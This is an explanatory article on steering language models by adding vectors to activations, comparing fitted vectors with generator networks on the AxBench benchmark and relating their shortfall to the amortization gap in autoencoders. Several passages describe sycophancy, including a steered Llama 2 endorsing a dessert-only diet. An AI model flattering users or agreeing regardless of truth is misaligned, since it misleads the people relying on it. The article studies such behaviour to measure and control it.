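# Do generated steering vectors fail on rare safety instructions?

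## Steering a model with fitted and generated vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal calculations as it runs. This changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, trace the idea to work on image generators in 2016, language models in 2022 and AI safety from late 2023. For most of that time, researchers had to make each vector from examples of one particular behaviour. Since 2025, shared networks can also generate a vector directly from a written instruction. It is an open question how well these networks handle instructions that are both unusual and important, such as rarely needed safety rules.

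### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector that runs through the stack at each token as a residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

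Steering uses this additive structure. It replaces h, the residual-stream vector at some layer, with h + αv, where v is a vector of the same dimension and the coefficient α sets the strength. Every later layer works from the altered vector. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The right size for α varies a great deal between models. For instance, the sycophancy experiments in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors of length one with coefficients of 2,000 on the Gemma model and 200 on Qwen.

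*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) makes a steering vector from just a pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate or indifference. The experimenter runs the model on both, subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers something else. The difference should capture roughly what separates a loving text from a hateful one, so adding it should make the answer more loving.

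One safety example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The vector in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) is the average difference in activations between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to many multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested it on a request about eating only dessert. When they added the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a multiplier of 2, the model endorsed the plan and praised it for saving the trouble of cooking. With a multiplier of −2, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

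One striking pair of replies is weak evidence of control, and later measurements are less impressive. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), varying the coefficient moved the rate of sycophancy on Gemma-3-12B between 63% and 82%, so most answers remained sycophantic even at the lowest rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector fitted to sycophancy about opinions changed the rate of that behaviour by 59%, while a vector fitted to sycophancy about facts changed it by only 19%. Two behaviours with the same name may therefore need different vectors.

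### Fitting a vector to one instruction

The steering instruction is a written description of the desired behaviour, which papers also call a concept or a steering prompt. The base prompt is the user's request that the steered model answers. In an example from *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), the base prompt is a request to explain how to sort lists of numbers, and the steering instruction is to produce output in C/C++ programming syntax.

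Individual fitting means computing or optimizing an intervention for one steering instruction from examples of it. The cheapest common method is DiffMean, short for difference in means. The experimenter collects some responses that show the behaviour and some that do not, runs the model over all of them, and records the activations at one layer. Then:

v = (average of h over the positive examples) − (average of h over the negative examples)

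If the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). Wu and colleagues used 144 examples for each instruction, half of them positive, and averaged over the tokens in each half. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, and in its setup DiffMean needs only a single pass over the examples and no training. But the method doesn't test whether adding v will produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest this is one reason why such methods tend to cause more side effects, for the same steering effect, than methods that learn from the model's output.

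Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which does learn from the model's output. Training starts with a provisional vector w. The training program runs the otherwise frozen model on a base prompt, adding a multiple of w to the activations, and computes the probability the model gives the example response. Gradient descent then adjusts w slightly to make that response more probable, and the process repeats with the next examples.

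To measure how strongly the concept is already present at each token, the program takes the dot product of w with the activation and sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies w by the average of the k largest values and adds the result. A penalty in the training objective pushes the remaining values towards zero. The same vector is thus trained both to detect the concept in a text and to induce it.

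Training of this kind sends gradients back through the model, so it takes more compute than recording activations. Yang and colleagues ran ReFT-r1 for three passes over the data. Wu and colleagues still put the cost at only about $0.008 per instruction with 144 examples. They also trained it with as few as six examples, three positive and three negative, and found that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of examples. The $0.008 is probably an underestimate. They priced each generated example at just under $0.00006, so 144 examples account for nearly all of the $0.008, leaving little or nothing for running the model.

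### Generating a vector from a written instruction

A steering generator is a shared network that turns any steering instruction into an intervention in one pass, with no fitting for that instruction. Sun and colleagues trained theirs, HyperSteer, on about 16,000 steering instructions with 72 base prompts for each. After training, a user can type a new instruction and get a vector for it immediately. Some other generators output a series of small changes to the activations instead of a single vector.

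One reason to generate vectors, even though fitting them is cheap, is scale. Sun and colleagues object that fitted vectors need new data and training for every new target. They found that the computation HyperSteer needed to reach a given loss fell as they added training instructions, while for ReFT-r1 it stayed about constant. They concede, though, that training the generator is expensive. At $0.008 each, 16,000 fitted vectors would cost about $130, and Wu and colleagues fitted and released ReFT-r1 vectors for a list of roughly that length. Someone with thousands of instructions, all known in advance and easy for a language model to illustrate, can probably afford to fit them.

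The case for generated vectors is stronger when nobody knows the instruction until the moment of use, because there are no examples to fit a vector to and a user is waiting. In *VISTA* (2026), a small network modelled on HyperSteer takes an estimate of a user's values, inferred from a few survey answers, and produces a vector for that user, which the system adds at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B. Nobody could have fitted that vector beforehand, because the target did not exist before the user answered. Unusual safety rules may well arrive similarly, for example when an operator writes a new restriction the day after an incident. This is a conjecture about how generators will be used, but it is why their behaviour on unfamiliar instructions matters more than their average behaviour.

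### What AxBench contains and how it scores

Most of what researchers know about steering generators comes from AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built to compare steering methods. Its steering instructions are labels for features from sparse autoencoders trained on Google's small Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Other language models then write a short label saying what each feature seems to respond to. The main test set has 500 instructions for each model and layer, and a larger collection has about 16,000.

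For each instruction, the benchmark draws ten everyday requests as base prompts. The steered model answers them, and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities: how well it expresses the steering instruction (the concept score), how relevant it is to the base prompt (the instruct score) and how readable it is (the fluency score). Wu and colleagues had tried a single combined rating, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the answer suited the request. They added the fluency score because a string of relevant but incoherent words could otherwise score well.

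The final steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, C, I and F:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In one case from the benchmark, the instruction is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the base prompt is about natural selection. Given a prompt written to induce the concept, the model compared nature to a master artist sculpting. The judge rated the answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, so the score is again 1.5.

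Under the formula, a single answer scores either 0 or from 1 to 2, so an average below 1 means that some answers scored 0. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.630, so at least 37% of its answers must have had a zero on one of the three qualities. DiffMean averaged 0.322, so at least 68% of its answers must have had one. Because a generator could easily beat one fitted vector and lose to another, any comparison with generated vectors depends on which fitted vector is used.

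Yang and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues checked the judge by having five people each rate 30 steered answers. The people's ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge is about as good as a person, but people do not agree especially well on this task, so small differences in score should not carry much weight.

A more basic limit is that nearly all the instructions name a topic or a manner of writing for the model to bring in. Examples include "References to rental services and associated equipment", "Biographical information about a person" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". In the set for layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, about 67% of the instructions concern ordinary text, 26% code and 8% mathematics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual words and miss higher-level abstractions.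 A public summary of *AxBench* mentions teaching a voice assistant to avoid spoilers, but the concept score can't reward a model for leaving something out.

Safety instructions often take a different form. "Do not give dosage advice for children unless the user is a clinician" is a prohibition that applies only under a condition. The steering score would also miss most of what makes a failure dangerous, because the instruct score measures only whether the answer is on topic. A harmful answer that is fluent and relevant loses no points for fluency or relevance. Yang and colleagues added tests of jailbreaks, refusals, social bias and truthfulness, among others, for reasons like this.

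An obvious objection to steering is that one could just put the instruction in the prompt. On AxBench, prompting scored 1.075 on the larger model, far above the fitted vectors. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a generator, FLAS, that beats prompting on the same benchmark. But when Yang and colleagues took eleven kinds of side effect into account, no activation steering method, including FLAS, had a stronger effect than prompting without doing more damage elsewhere. Steering still has the advantage that its strength is adjustable, and Sun and colleagues point out that prompts are open to jailbreaks and that models can stop following them.

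Tests of generators on AxBench use held-in instructions, which the generator saw in training, and held-out instructions, which it did not. The base prompts are new in both cases, so the held-in test measures generalization only to new requests. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 have no held-out scores in these comparisons because they need examples of an instruction to produce a vector for it. The main results for HyperSteer and FLAS therefore show how well a generator handles unfamiliar instructions, but not how it compares with vectors fitted to those instructions. Wu and colleagues did make that comparison for an early generator of their own, which they trained to reproduce ReFT-r1 vectors from the written instructions. They kept the 500 test instructions out of its training, then steered with the vectors it produced for them. The generated vectors scored 0.415 on the smaller Gemma-2 model and 0.466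 on the larger one, while vectors fitted to the same instructions scored 0.509 and 0.630.

Those were ordinary AxBench instructions. For safety, the same comparison needs to be made on rare safety instructions, meaning ones unlike most of the generator's training data. It would show how much worse the generated vector is than the best vector that fitting could have found for the same instruction, and whether this shortfall is larger than it is for common instructions. In other kinds of shared network, the shortfall is called the amortization gap, and researchers have measured it. Nobody appears to have measured it for rare safety instructions, so any answer has to rest largely on indirect evidence from those other networks and from steering experiments designed to measure something else.

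## How steering generators work

How a generated intervention might fail depends on what the generator takes as input, what it can output and what its training optimizes. Of the roughly thirty steering methods that Yang and colleagues catalogue, only HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer use one trained network for all instructions. HyperTransport does the same for image generators, and its paper has the clearest comparison with the resources needed to fit each intervention individually.

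### HyperSteer

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs parameters for another network. HyperSteer is a hypernetwork that outputs a steering vector, written Δ. Sun and colleagues built it from a copy of Gemma-2, the model they wanted to steer, and trained the copy's weights.

The copy processes the steering instruction like any other text. A small feed-forward network then takes the last layer's output at the instruction's final token from the residual stream and converts it into Δ. In Gemma, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the final token's stream can reflect the whole instruction. The original Gemma then answers the base prompt while the program adds Δ to its residual stream at layer 20, at every token.

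Sun and colleagues tried three variants. In the simplest, the hypernetwork's only input is the instruction, so the vector is the same for every base prompt, and a user could compute it once and store it, like a DiffMean vector. In the second, the input is the instruction followed by the base prompt, such as the instruction to use C/C++ syntax and then the request to explain sorting.

The third variant uses cross-attention. The original Gemma first processes the base prompt, and the hypernetwork receives the resulting activations at layer 20. In each of its own layers, the hypernetwork compares every instruction token with those activations and takes in an average weighted toward the best matches. This variant scored highest by a wide margin.

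The cross-attention variant may still adjust its vectors fairly little to the base prompt. When Sun and colleagues compared 2,500 vectors for ten instructions, the cross-attention variant's vectors for the same instruction pointed in similar directions whatever the base prompt was. The instruction tokens also tended to put most of their weight on the same few tokens of the base prompt. Some of the variant's advantage might come from the vector's length instead of its direction. The instruction-only variant always outputs a vector of length one, and a separate step sets the strength, while the other two variants set the length themselves.

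#### Two ways to train it

Each training example consists of a steering instruction, a base prompt and a response that GPT-4o-mini wrote to satisfy both. As with ReFT-r1, the loss is lower the more probability the steered model gives that response:

loss = − Σ log p(next token of the response | base prompt, earlier tokens, Δ)

Training backpropagates the loss through the frozen Gemma to Δ, and from Δ to the hypernetwork's weights. Each ReFT-r1 vector is trained for only one instruction, but an update to HyperSteer's weights changes the vectors for all instructions, so an update that improves one vector can make another worse.

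Sun and colleagues made three training passes over the full collection of about 1.15 million examples. The requests came from collections of general instructions and school mathematics problems. They also tried responses written by Gemma itself, but GPT-4o-mini's responses gave better steering scores. They suspect this may be partly because the judge is also GPT-4o-mini and might give higher scores to text like its own.

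The alternative is to fit a vector Δ* to each training instruction first and train the hypernetwork to reproduce it. Wu and colleagues had trained their early generator to do this. Sun and colleagues tested it on the instruction-only variant, using ReFT-r1 vectors as targets and this loss:

loss = 1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos), so the total is 3(1 − cos) and depends only on the angle. Two generated vectors at the same angle from Δ* therefore get the same reconstruction loss, even if one produces the right behaviour and the other produces gibberish. The language-modelling loss can distinguish them. Reconstruction also requires thousands of vectors to be fitted in advance, and the hypernetwork will copy their flaws. In a small test on ten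 instructions, neither objective was clearly better, and Sun and colleagues kept the language-modelling loss.

#### Size and cost

HyperSteer's cross-attention hypernetwork is about as large as the model it steers. The version for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma has 22 layers and 0.998 times as many parameters as Gemma. In a separate small test, cutting the hypernetwork from 20 layers to 2 lowered the score more on instructions held out of training (by about 0.07) than on those used in training (by about 0.03).

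To compare training costs, Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on collections of different sizes until it matched ReFT-r1's average loss on ten instructions. Fitting one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. For HyperSteer, they fitted a curve to the number of operations per instruction, in trillions, when the collection has c instructions:

cost per instruction ≈ 87.7 + 1,521 · e^(−0.0034c)

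By this formula, HyperSteer takes more computation per instruction than ReFT-r1 until the collection reaches about 280 instructions. With 16,000 instructions, it takes about 88 trillion operations for each, less than a seventh of the 666 trillion that ReFT-r1 uses. The saving is small in absolute terms, because a modern graphics processor (GPU) can perform 666 trillion operations in a few seconds. The ten test instructions were also part of every training collection, so the curve shows the computation needed to match ReFT-r1 on instructions the generator has already seen. Matching it on unfamiliar instructions could take much more.

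Some published results for HyperSteer come from a smaller version, which Yang and colleagues retrained with four layers on 500 instructions, about 3% of the full collection. Their results are informative about side effects, but they probably understate what the full version can do.

### FLAS

HyperSteer moves the activations at all tokens in the same direction. Jin and colleagues suspected that restrictions like this were keeping steering behind prompting, so FLAS (flow-based activation steering) uses a velocity field instead of a vector. The velocity field is a network, v(h, t, c), that takes an activation h, a time t and an instruction c, and outputs the direction and speed at which h should move. FLAS then moves the activation in N steps, a procedure known as Euler's method:

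hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Jin and colleagues used three steps and a flow time T of 2, so each step moves the activation by two thirds of the velocity at its current point. Suppose an activation starts at (1, 1) and the velocities it meets are (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 0). It moves to (1, 3), then (3, 3), then (5, 3). Only the last point goes on to the next layer, so for this activation, adding the vector (4, 2) would have had the same effect. But an activation that starts elsewhere can meet different velocities and move in another direction.

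The actual paths bend. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the late ones, with cosines below 0.25, while the late steps pointed in largely the same direction. Cutting FLAS to a single step lowered its scores considerably, and using more than three steps made no significant difference.

The flow time T sets the strength of the steering. The number of steps stays at three, so a larger T makes each step longer. If the velocity were always the same vector δ, the steps would add up to Tδ, and FLAS would reduce to ordinary steering with T as the coefficient. During training, the program draws T at random between 0.5 and 2, so the network learns to work at a range of strengths. In their main tests, Jin and colleagues kept T at 2 for every instruction, whereas AxBench uses a separate set of requests to pick the best strength for each fitted vector. Not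 having to tune the strength is an advantage when someone has just written a safety rule.

#### Why each token moves differently

A single transformer-style block, the FlowBlock, computes the velocities. At each token, the activations first attend to the instruction through cross-attention, whereas in HyperSteer the instruction attends to the activations. The FlowBlock then uses self-attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network to turn the result into a velocity.

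Tokens get different velocities because their activations and preceding tokens differ. Jin and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.294 between the total changes at different tokens, whereas a single vector would give 1. FLAS also computes a change for each new token as the model generates it, so the steering can depend on the answer as well as the base prompt.

The FlowBlock gets the instruction from a frozen encoder made of Gemma's token embeddings and first two layers. This may be enough for an AxBench label, which is usually a short phrase. But two layers may not be able to represent how a prohibition relates to its conditions and exceptions, though the FlowBlock could represent some of this itself. Training also limited instructions to 64 tokens, and a detailed safety rule could easily be longer.

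#### Training and running costs

Like HyperSteer, FLAS is trained to make example responses more probable, with an added penalty for moving activations the same way for different instructions. It uses the same AxBench data, minus 500 instructions that Jin and colleagues set aside for testing. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters (excluding the frozen encoder), about one twenty-seventh of HyperSteer's total. Each steered model needs its own FlowBlock.

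FLAS slows generation more than HyperSteer does, because it has to compute three velocities for every token of the answer. Jin and colleagues timed both generators on the smaller Gemma. HyperSteer raised the time to process the base prompt from 35 to 124 milliseconds, but had almost no effect on the time per new token. FLAS raised the prompt time to only 55 milliseconds, but raised the time per new token from about 34 to 52 milliseconds. By these timings, FLAS is slower overall for answers longer than four tokens. Jin and colleagues expect standard optimizations to roughly halve the slowdown per token.

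### UniSteer

The training of HyperSteer and FLAS depends on what the steered model writes. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains a network on the activations themselves. The network learns what a model's activations look like when the model processes, say, a harmless or sycophantic reply, and is then used to edit new activations until they look similar.

The method is flow matching, which researchers developed mainly for generating images. The program runs the frozen language model over a text that has a known property and records an activation, a₁. It then draws random noise a₀ with the same number of dimensions, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

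aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁

The network predicts a₁ − a₀, the velocity that leads from the noise a₀ to the activation a₁. Its inputs are the mixture, the time t, a description of the property, the layer and the token's position. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true velocities. For example, if the noise is (0, 2), the activation is (4, 0) and t is 0.5, the mixture is (2, 1) and the true velocity is (4, −2).

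The network usually can't predict the velocity exactly, because many combinations of noise and activation pass through the same point. The best prediction is the average velocity over all of them, weighted by how likely each combination is given the description. After training, the generator starts from random noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocities to t = 1, which should produce an activation typical of text that fits the description.

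#### Editing an activation

UniSteer moves the model's current activation only part of the way back towards noise, because starting from pure noise would lose the information it holds about the base prompt. The activation starts at t = 1, and UniSteer follows the flow backwards to t = 1 − λ, conditioned on a description of the original text. It then follows the flow forwards to t = 1, conditioned on the target description, and puts the result back into the model at a middle layer. A larger λ allows a bigger change to the activation. Shi and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for AxBench instructions, but only 0.1 for tests where an answer had to meet up to ten requirements at once.

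A second setting, the guidance scale, controls how much weight the description has. During training, the program sometimes leaves the description blank, so the network also learns a velocity without one. When editing, UniSteer multiplies the difference between the velocities with and without the description by this scale. Shi and colleagues tried scales from 50 to 70 for AxBench and from 5 to 30 for the other steering tests. They also varied the number of steps from 10 to 50.

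UniSteer's settings were tuned separately for each steered model and benchmark. UniSteer needs no fitting for a new instruction, but someone still has to choose the settings, and a rare safety rule has no benchmark for tuning them. The best settings differ so much between kinds of instruction that a poor choice could be mistaken for a failure of the generator.

#### What it learned from

UniSteer's training data are the most relevant to safety of the four systems. Shi and colleagues combined about 270,000 examples from several sources:

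- AxBench, for topics and manners of writing
- RECAST, for answers that must meet several explicit requirements
- Persona Vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination
- HelpSteer, for ratings of qualities such as helpfulness
- HH-RLHF, for attempts to provoke harmful answers and for human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness

Where a source had only a category or a rating, Shi and colleagues turned it into a short description such as "Be evil." For examples with several requirements, they wrote one combined description. UniSteer was therefore trained on refusal and harmlessness as broad traits, which are much broader than a rule about dosage advice for children with an exception for clinicians. They also designed the training mixture to cover every family of attributes in their benchmarks, so good results there don't show that UniSteer can handle a new family.

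The network is a transformer that receives the description through a frozen text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Shi and colleagues trained a separate network for each steered model, making ten passes through the data on two GPUs. The loss depends only on activations, so the network can be trained without sending gradients through the language model.

As with DiffMean, the disadvantage is that training does not check whether the edited activation produces the intended behaviour. Some evidence suggests that the edits are at least sensibly placed. When a description required the answer to start in a certain way, edits near the beginning of the answer matched a vector fitted to that requirement much more closely than later edits did.

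### HyperTransport

*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) steers image generators towards styles and settings such as ukiyo-e or a neon alley. Each concept is described in up to 32 sentences. CLIP, an encoder trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors, turns each sentence into a vector. The steering generator takes the average of these vectors as input. Since CLIP also encodes images, a user can supply a reference picture instead, even though HyperTransport was trained only on text.

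A small feed-forward network converts the CLIP vector into two numbers, w and b, for every dimension of the activations at many layers. Each activation value a then becomes

(1 − λ) · a + λ · (w · a + b)

The function w · a + b is an affine map. With w = 0.5 and b = 2, an activation value of a = 3 becomes 3.5 at full strength (λ = 1) and 3.25 at half strength. Ordinary steering sets w = 1, so every value in a dimension shifts by the same amount. When w is not 1, the size of the shift depends on the activation, but the map is still the same for every base prompt.

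#### A loss without matched pairs

HyperSteer and FLAS need a model response for each combination of instruction and base prompt. HyperTransport needs only a set of prompts that contain the concept and a set that do not. Its loss comes from *LinEAS* (2025), which fits steering maps to one concept at a time. The loss is meant to make the steered activations on prompts without the concept match the distribution of ordinary activations on prompts with it.

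The program compares the two distributions one dimension at a time using the Wasserstein distance, which in one dimension only requires sorting. If the steered values are 4, 1 and 2 and the target values are 3, 6 and 2, the sorted lists are 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 6. The distance is the average of the differences 1, 1 and 2, or about 1.33. The loss adds up these distances over all dimensions and layers. *LinEAS* optimizes all the layers together because a change in one layer affects the activations in the next, and Maiorca and colleagues do the same through the frozen image generator.

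#### Cost compared with individual fitting

HyperTransport has between 4.7 and 5.9 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the image generator's size. Maiorca and colleagues contrast this with HyperSteer, whose size they consider a practical limitation. HyperTransport can be this small in large part because it leaves the interpretation of the concept to CLIP. *VISTA*'s hypernetwork for Llama-3-8B is even smaller, with 2.4 million parameters, and it too starts from a compact representation instead of raw text.

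Training the generator on 610 concepts took about 64 GPU-hours. Fitting maps to them individually with *LinEAS* would take about 170, or nearly 17 minutes per concept. At that rate, training the generator uses less GPU time than fitting maps individually once there are more than about 230 concepts. The comparable figure for HyperSteer was about 280 instructions, although the two calculations measure different things.

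Once training is over, the difference is much larger. HyperTransport produces the maps for a new concept in 0.258 seconds for one image generator and 0.078 seconds for the other. *LinEAS* takes 936 and 543 seconds, about 3,600 and 7,000 times as long. Maiorca and colleagues warn that the times are not directly comparable, because HyperTransport's leave out the initial training.

The experiment is also useful for studying the amortization gap. Maiorca and colleagues used the same form of map, at the same layers, for HyperTransport and the individually fitted methods, so any difference in quality must come from how each method arrives at w and b. HyperTransport came close to *LinEAS* on concepts it had not seen. That is encouraging, but styles and settings affect a whole image, and the same map applies at every location in it. A safety rule that should apply only under certain conditions is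 a different kind of target.

A comparison like this would be harder to set up for FLAS and UniSteer. A fitted vector is a fair reference for HyperSteer's instruction-only variant because that variant also uses a single vector for every base prompt. FLAS can change each token differently, so it might beat the best fitted vector on an instruction and still fall well short of the best change it could have made.

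| Generator | Input | Output | Does the change depend on the base prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, instruction only | The steering instruction | One vector for all tokens | No |
| HyperSteer, base prompt appended | The instruction and the text of the base prompt | One vector for all tokens | Yes |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | The instruction and the steered model's activations on the base prompt | One vector for all tokens | Yes |
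| FLAS | The instruction, the current activations and the time | A velocity for each token at each of three steps | Yes, and on the answer so far |
| UniSteer | Descriptions of the original and target text, the activation, its layer and its position | A regenerated activation for each token | Yes, through the activation |
| HyperTransport | A CLIP vector for the concept | A multiplier and a shift for each activation dimension | The map does not, but the size of the shift varies with the activation |

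## The amortization gap in models where it has been measured

A generated intervention can fall short because its form is too limited, or because the generator doesn't produce the best intervention of that form. The second shortfall is called the amortization gap. Researchers first separated the two in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data such as images. Later work found a similar amortization gap in sparse autoencoders, the source of AxBench's labels.

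### One encoder for every image

A variational autoencoder has a decoder and an encoder. The decoder turns a latent code z, which is a short list of numbers, into a probability for each pixel of an image x. The encoder maps an image to the codes that could have produced it.

Training should make the images in the dataset as probable as possible under the decoder. The probability of an image is

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

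where p(z) is a prior distribution over codes, usually a standard normal distribution. The integral covers every possible code, which makes it too expensive to compute. But almost all codes produce something that looks nothing like x, so the ones that matter are those in the posterior p(z | x), the distribution of codes that plausibly produced this image. The posterior is also too hard to compute exactly, so a variational autoencoder approximates it with a simpler distribution q. Typically, q is an independent normal distribution for each dimension of z. With 50 dimensions, that means 50 averages and 50 variances.

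Earlier methods optimized these 100 numbers separately for each image. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs them in a single pass. This is called amortized inference because training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every image it later processes.

The standard measure of how well q suits an image is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

L[q] = average, over codes z drawn from q, of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

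The ELBO is high when q favours codes that are plausible under the prior and reproduce the image, without concentrating more narrowly than the evidence allows. For any q,

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the ELBO can never exceed log p(x). The inference gap is the difference between log p(x) and the ELBO.

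For example, suppose there are only two codes, A and B, with equal prior probability. The decoder gives the image a probability of 0.8 given A and 0.2 given B. Then p(x) is 0.5, its logarithm is −0.693, and the posterior gives A a probability of 80%. If q gives each code a probability of 50%, the ELBO is −0.916 and the inference gap is 0.223.

### Splitting the inference gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided this gap in two. If q* is the best distribution of the permitted form for a given image, then

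approximation gap = log p(x) − L[q*]

amortization gap = L[q*] − L[q]

and the two add up to the inference gap. In the example, suppose the permitted form can't put more than 70% on either code. The best q then puts 70% on A, and its ELBO is 0.028 below log p(x). An encoder that outputs 50% loses a further 0.195. A more flexible form could remove the loss of 0.028, while a better encoder could remove the loss of 0.195.

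To find q*, Cremer and colleagues ignored the encoder and optimized the averages and variances for each image separately. They started from the prior and took gradient steps until the ELBO had stopped improving for 1,000 steps. For log p(x), they computed two lower bounds by intensive sampling and used the higher one. On simulated images, a matching upper bound was within 0.1 nats for the two easier datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms. Losing one nat makes an image about 2.7 times less probable.)

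The amortization gap depends on how well the separate optimization works. If it stops short of the true q*, the measured amortization gap will be too small and the approximation gap too large. Optimizing each image is also slow, so the measurements cover only 1,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). Cremer and colleagues used both the simple form of q described above and a flexible form, which passes the normal distributions through a series of learned transformations. The gaps, in nats, were:

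| Dataset | Form of q | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with a larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | not tested |

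The two gaps are about equal on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the amortization gap is much larger than the other. Part of the increase comes from image size, since a simplified CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 binary values and an MNIST image has 784. Per value, the amortization gap for the simple form is still about seven times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

The larger encoder, with 500 units in each hidden layer instead of 200, reduced the amortization gap in all four comparisons. A more flexible q can also reduce the gap. In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues kept a trained decoder fixed and paired it with deliberately weak encoders that had no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with the simple form of q and about 13 with either of two flexible forms. The flexible forms use learned transformations, whose parameters give the weak encoder extra capacity. An improvement that seems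 to come from a better form of q may therefore come from better amortization. Comparisons between steering generators with different kinds of output have the same ambiguity.

The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder adapts during training. On MNIST, the best flexible q was 0.43 nats better than the best simple q when the decoder had trained with the simple form, but 23 nats better when it had trained with the flexible form. In each case, the decoder had learned posteriors that suited the form it trained with. A frozen language model can't adapt to a steering generator in this way.

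### Encoders on new images

The table covers only images the encoder had trained on. Cremer and colleagues also trained several models on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and tracked both gaps on small samples of training and validation images. The approximation gap was about the same on both samples, but in every model the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. The larger encoder had helped on training images, but on validation images it did significantly worse than an ordinary encoder with a flexible q, although the two models had similar values of log p(x).

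Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated the encoder's share of overfitting. They trained a variational autoencoder for 1,000 passes over MNIST and saved copies during training. Its performance on test images got worse as training continued. They then kept each saved decoder fixed and retrained only the encoder on the test images. With the retrained encoders, test performance was nearly constant across the saved copies. The decoder had barely overfitted, so most of the decline came from the encoder.

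Zhang and colleagues measure a slightly different gap from the amortization gap that Cremer and colleagues define, which exists on training images too. They assume that the encoder is already optimal on its training images and measure the additional loss on new ones. Their reference is also a shared encoder, so it may not match the best q for each image. If it doesn't, the true gap is larger than the one they measure.

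Training the encoder on an equal mix of real images and images generated by the decoder narrowed the gap without changing the encoder's architecture. On black-and-white MNIST, the code length for test images fell from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, a reduction of about 10 bits per image. The encoder evidently had enough capacity to do better but too few training examples.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) found in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that giving the encoder too much capacity can make a model worse. On MNIST test images, a larger encoder increased the inference gap from 8.54 to 11.32 nats. It also lowered log p(x) by 0.5 nats, which means the decoder trained with it had become worse too. More capacity doesn't always harm shared networks, though. When Sun and colleagues made HyperSteer's hypernetwork smaller, its score fell more on held-out instructions than on held-in ones.

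Shu and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the encoder's input during training, so that similar images would get similar outputs. The inference gap on test images fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a set of object silhouettes, but rose from 12.03 to 12.56 on Omniglot. Omniglot has about 1,600 handwritten characters with only 20 drawings of each, so the noise may help less when there are many kinds of input and few examples of each, though one small difference is weak evidence for that.

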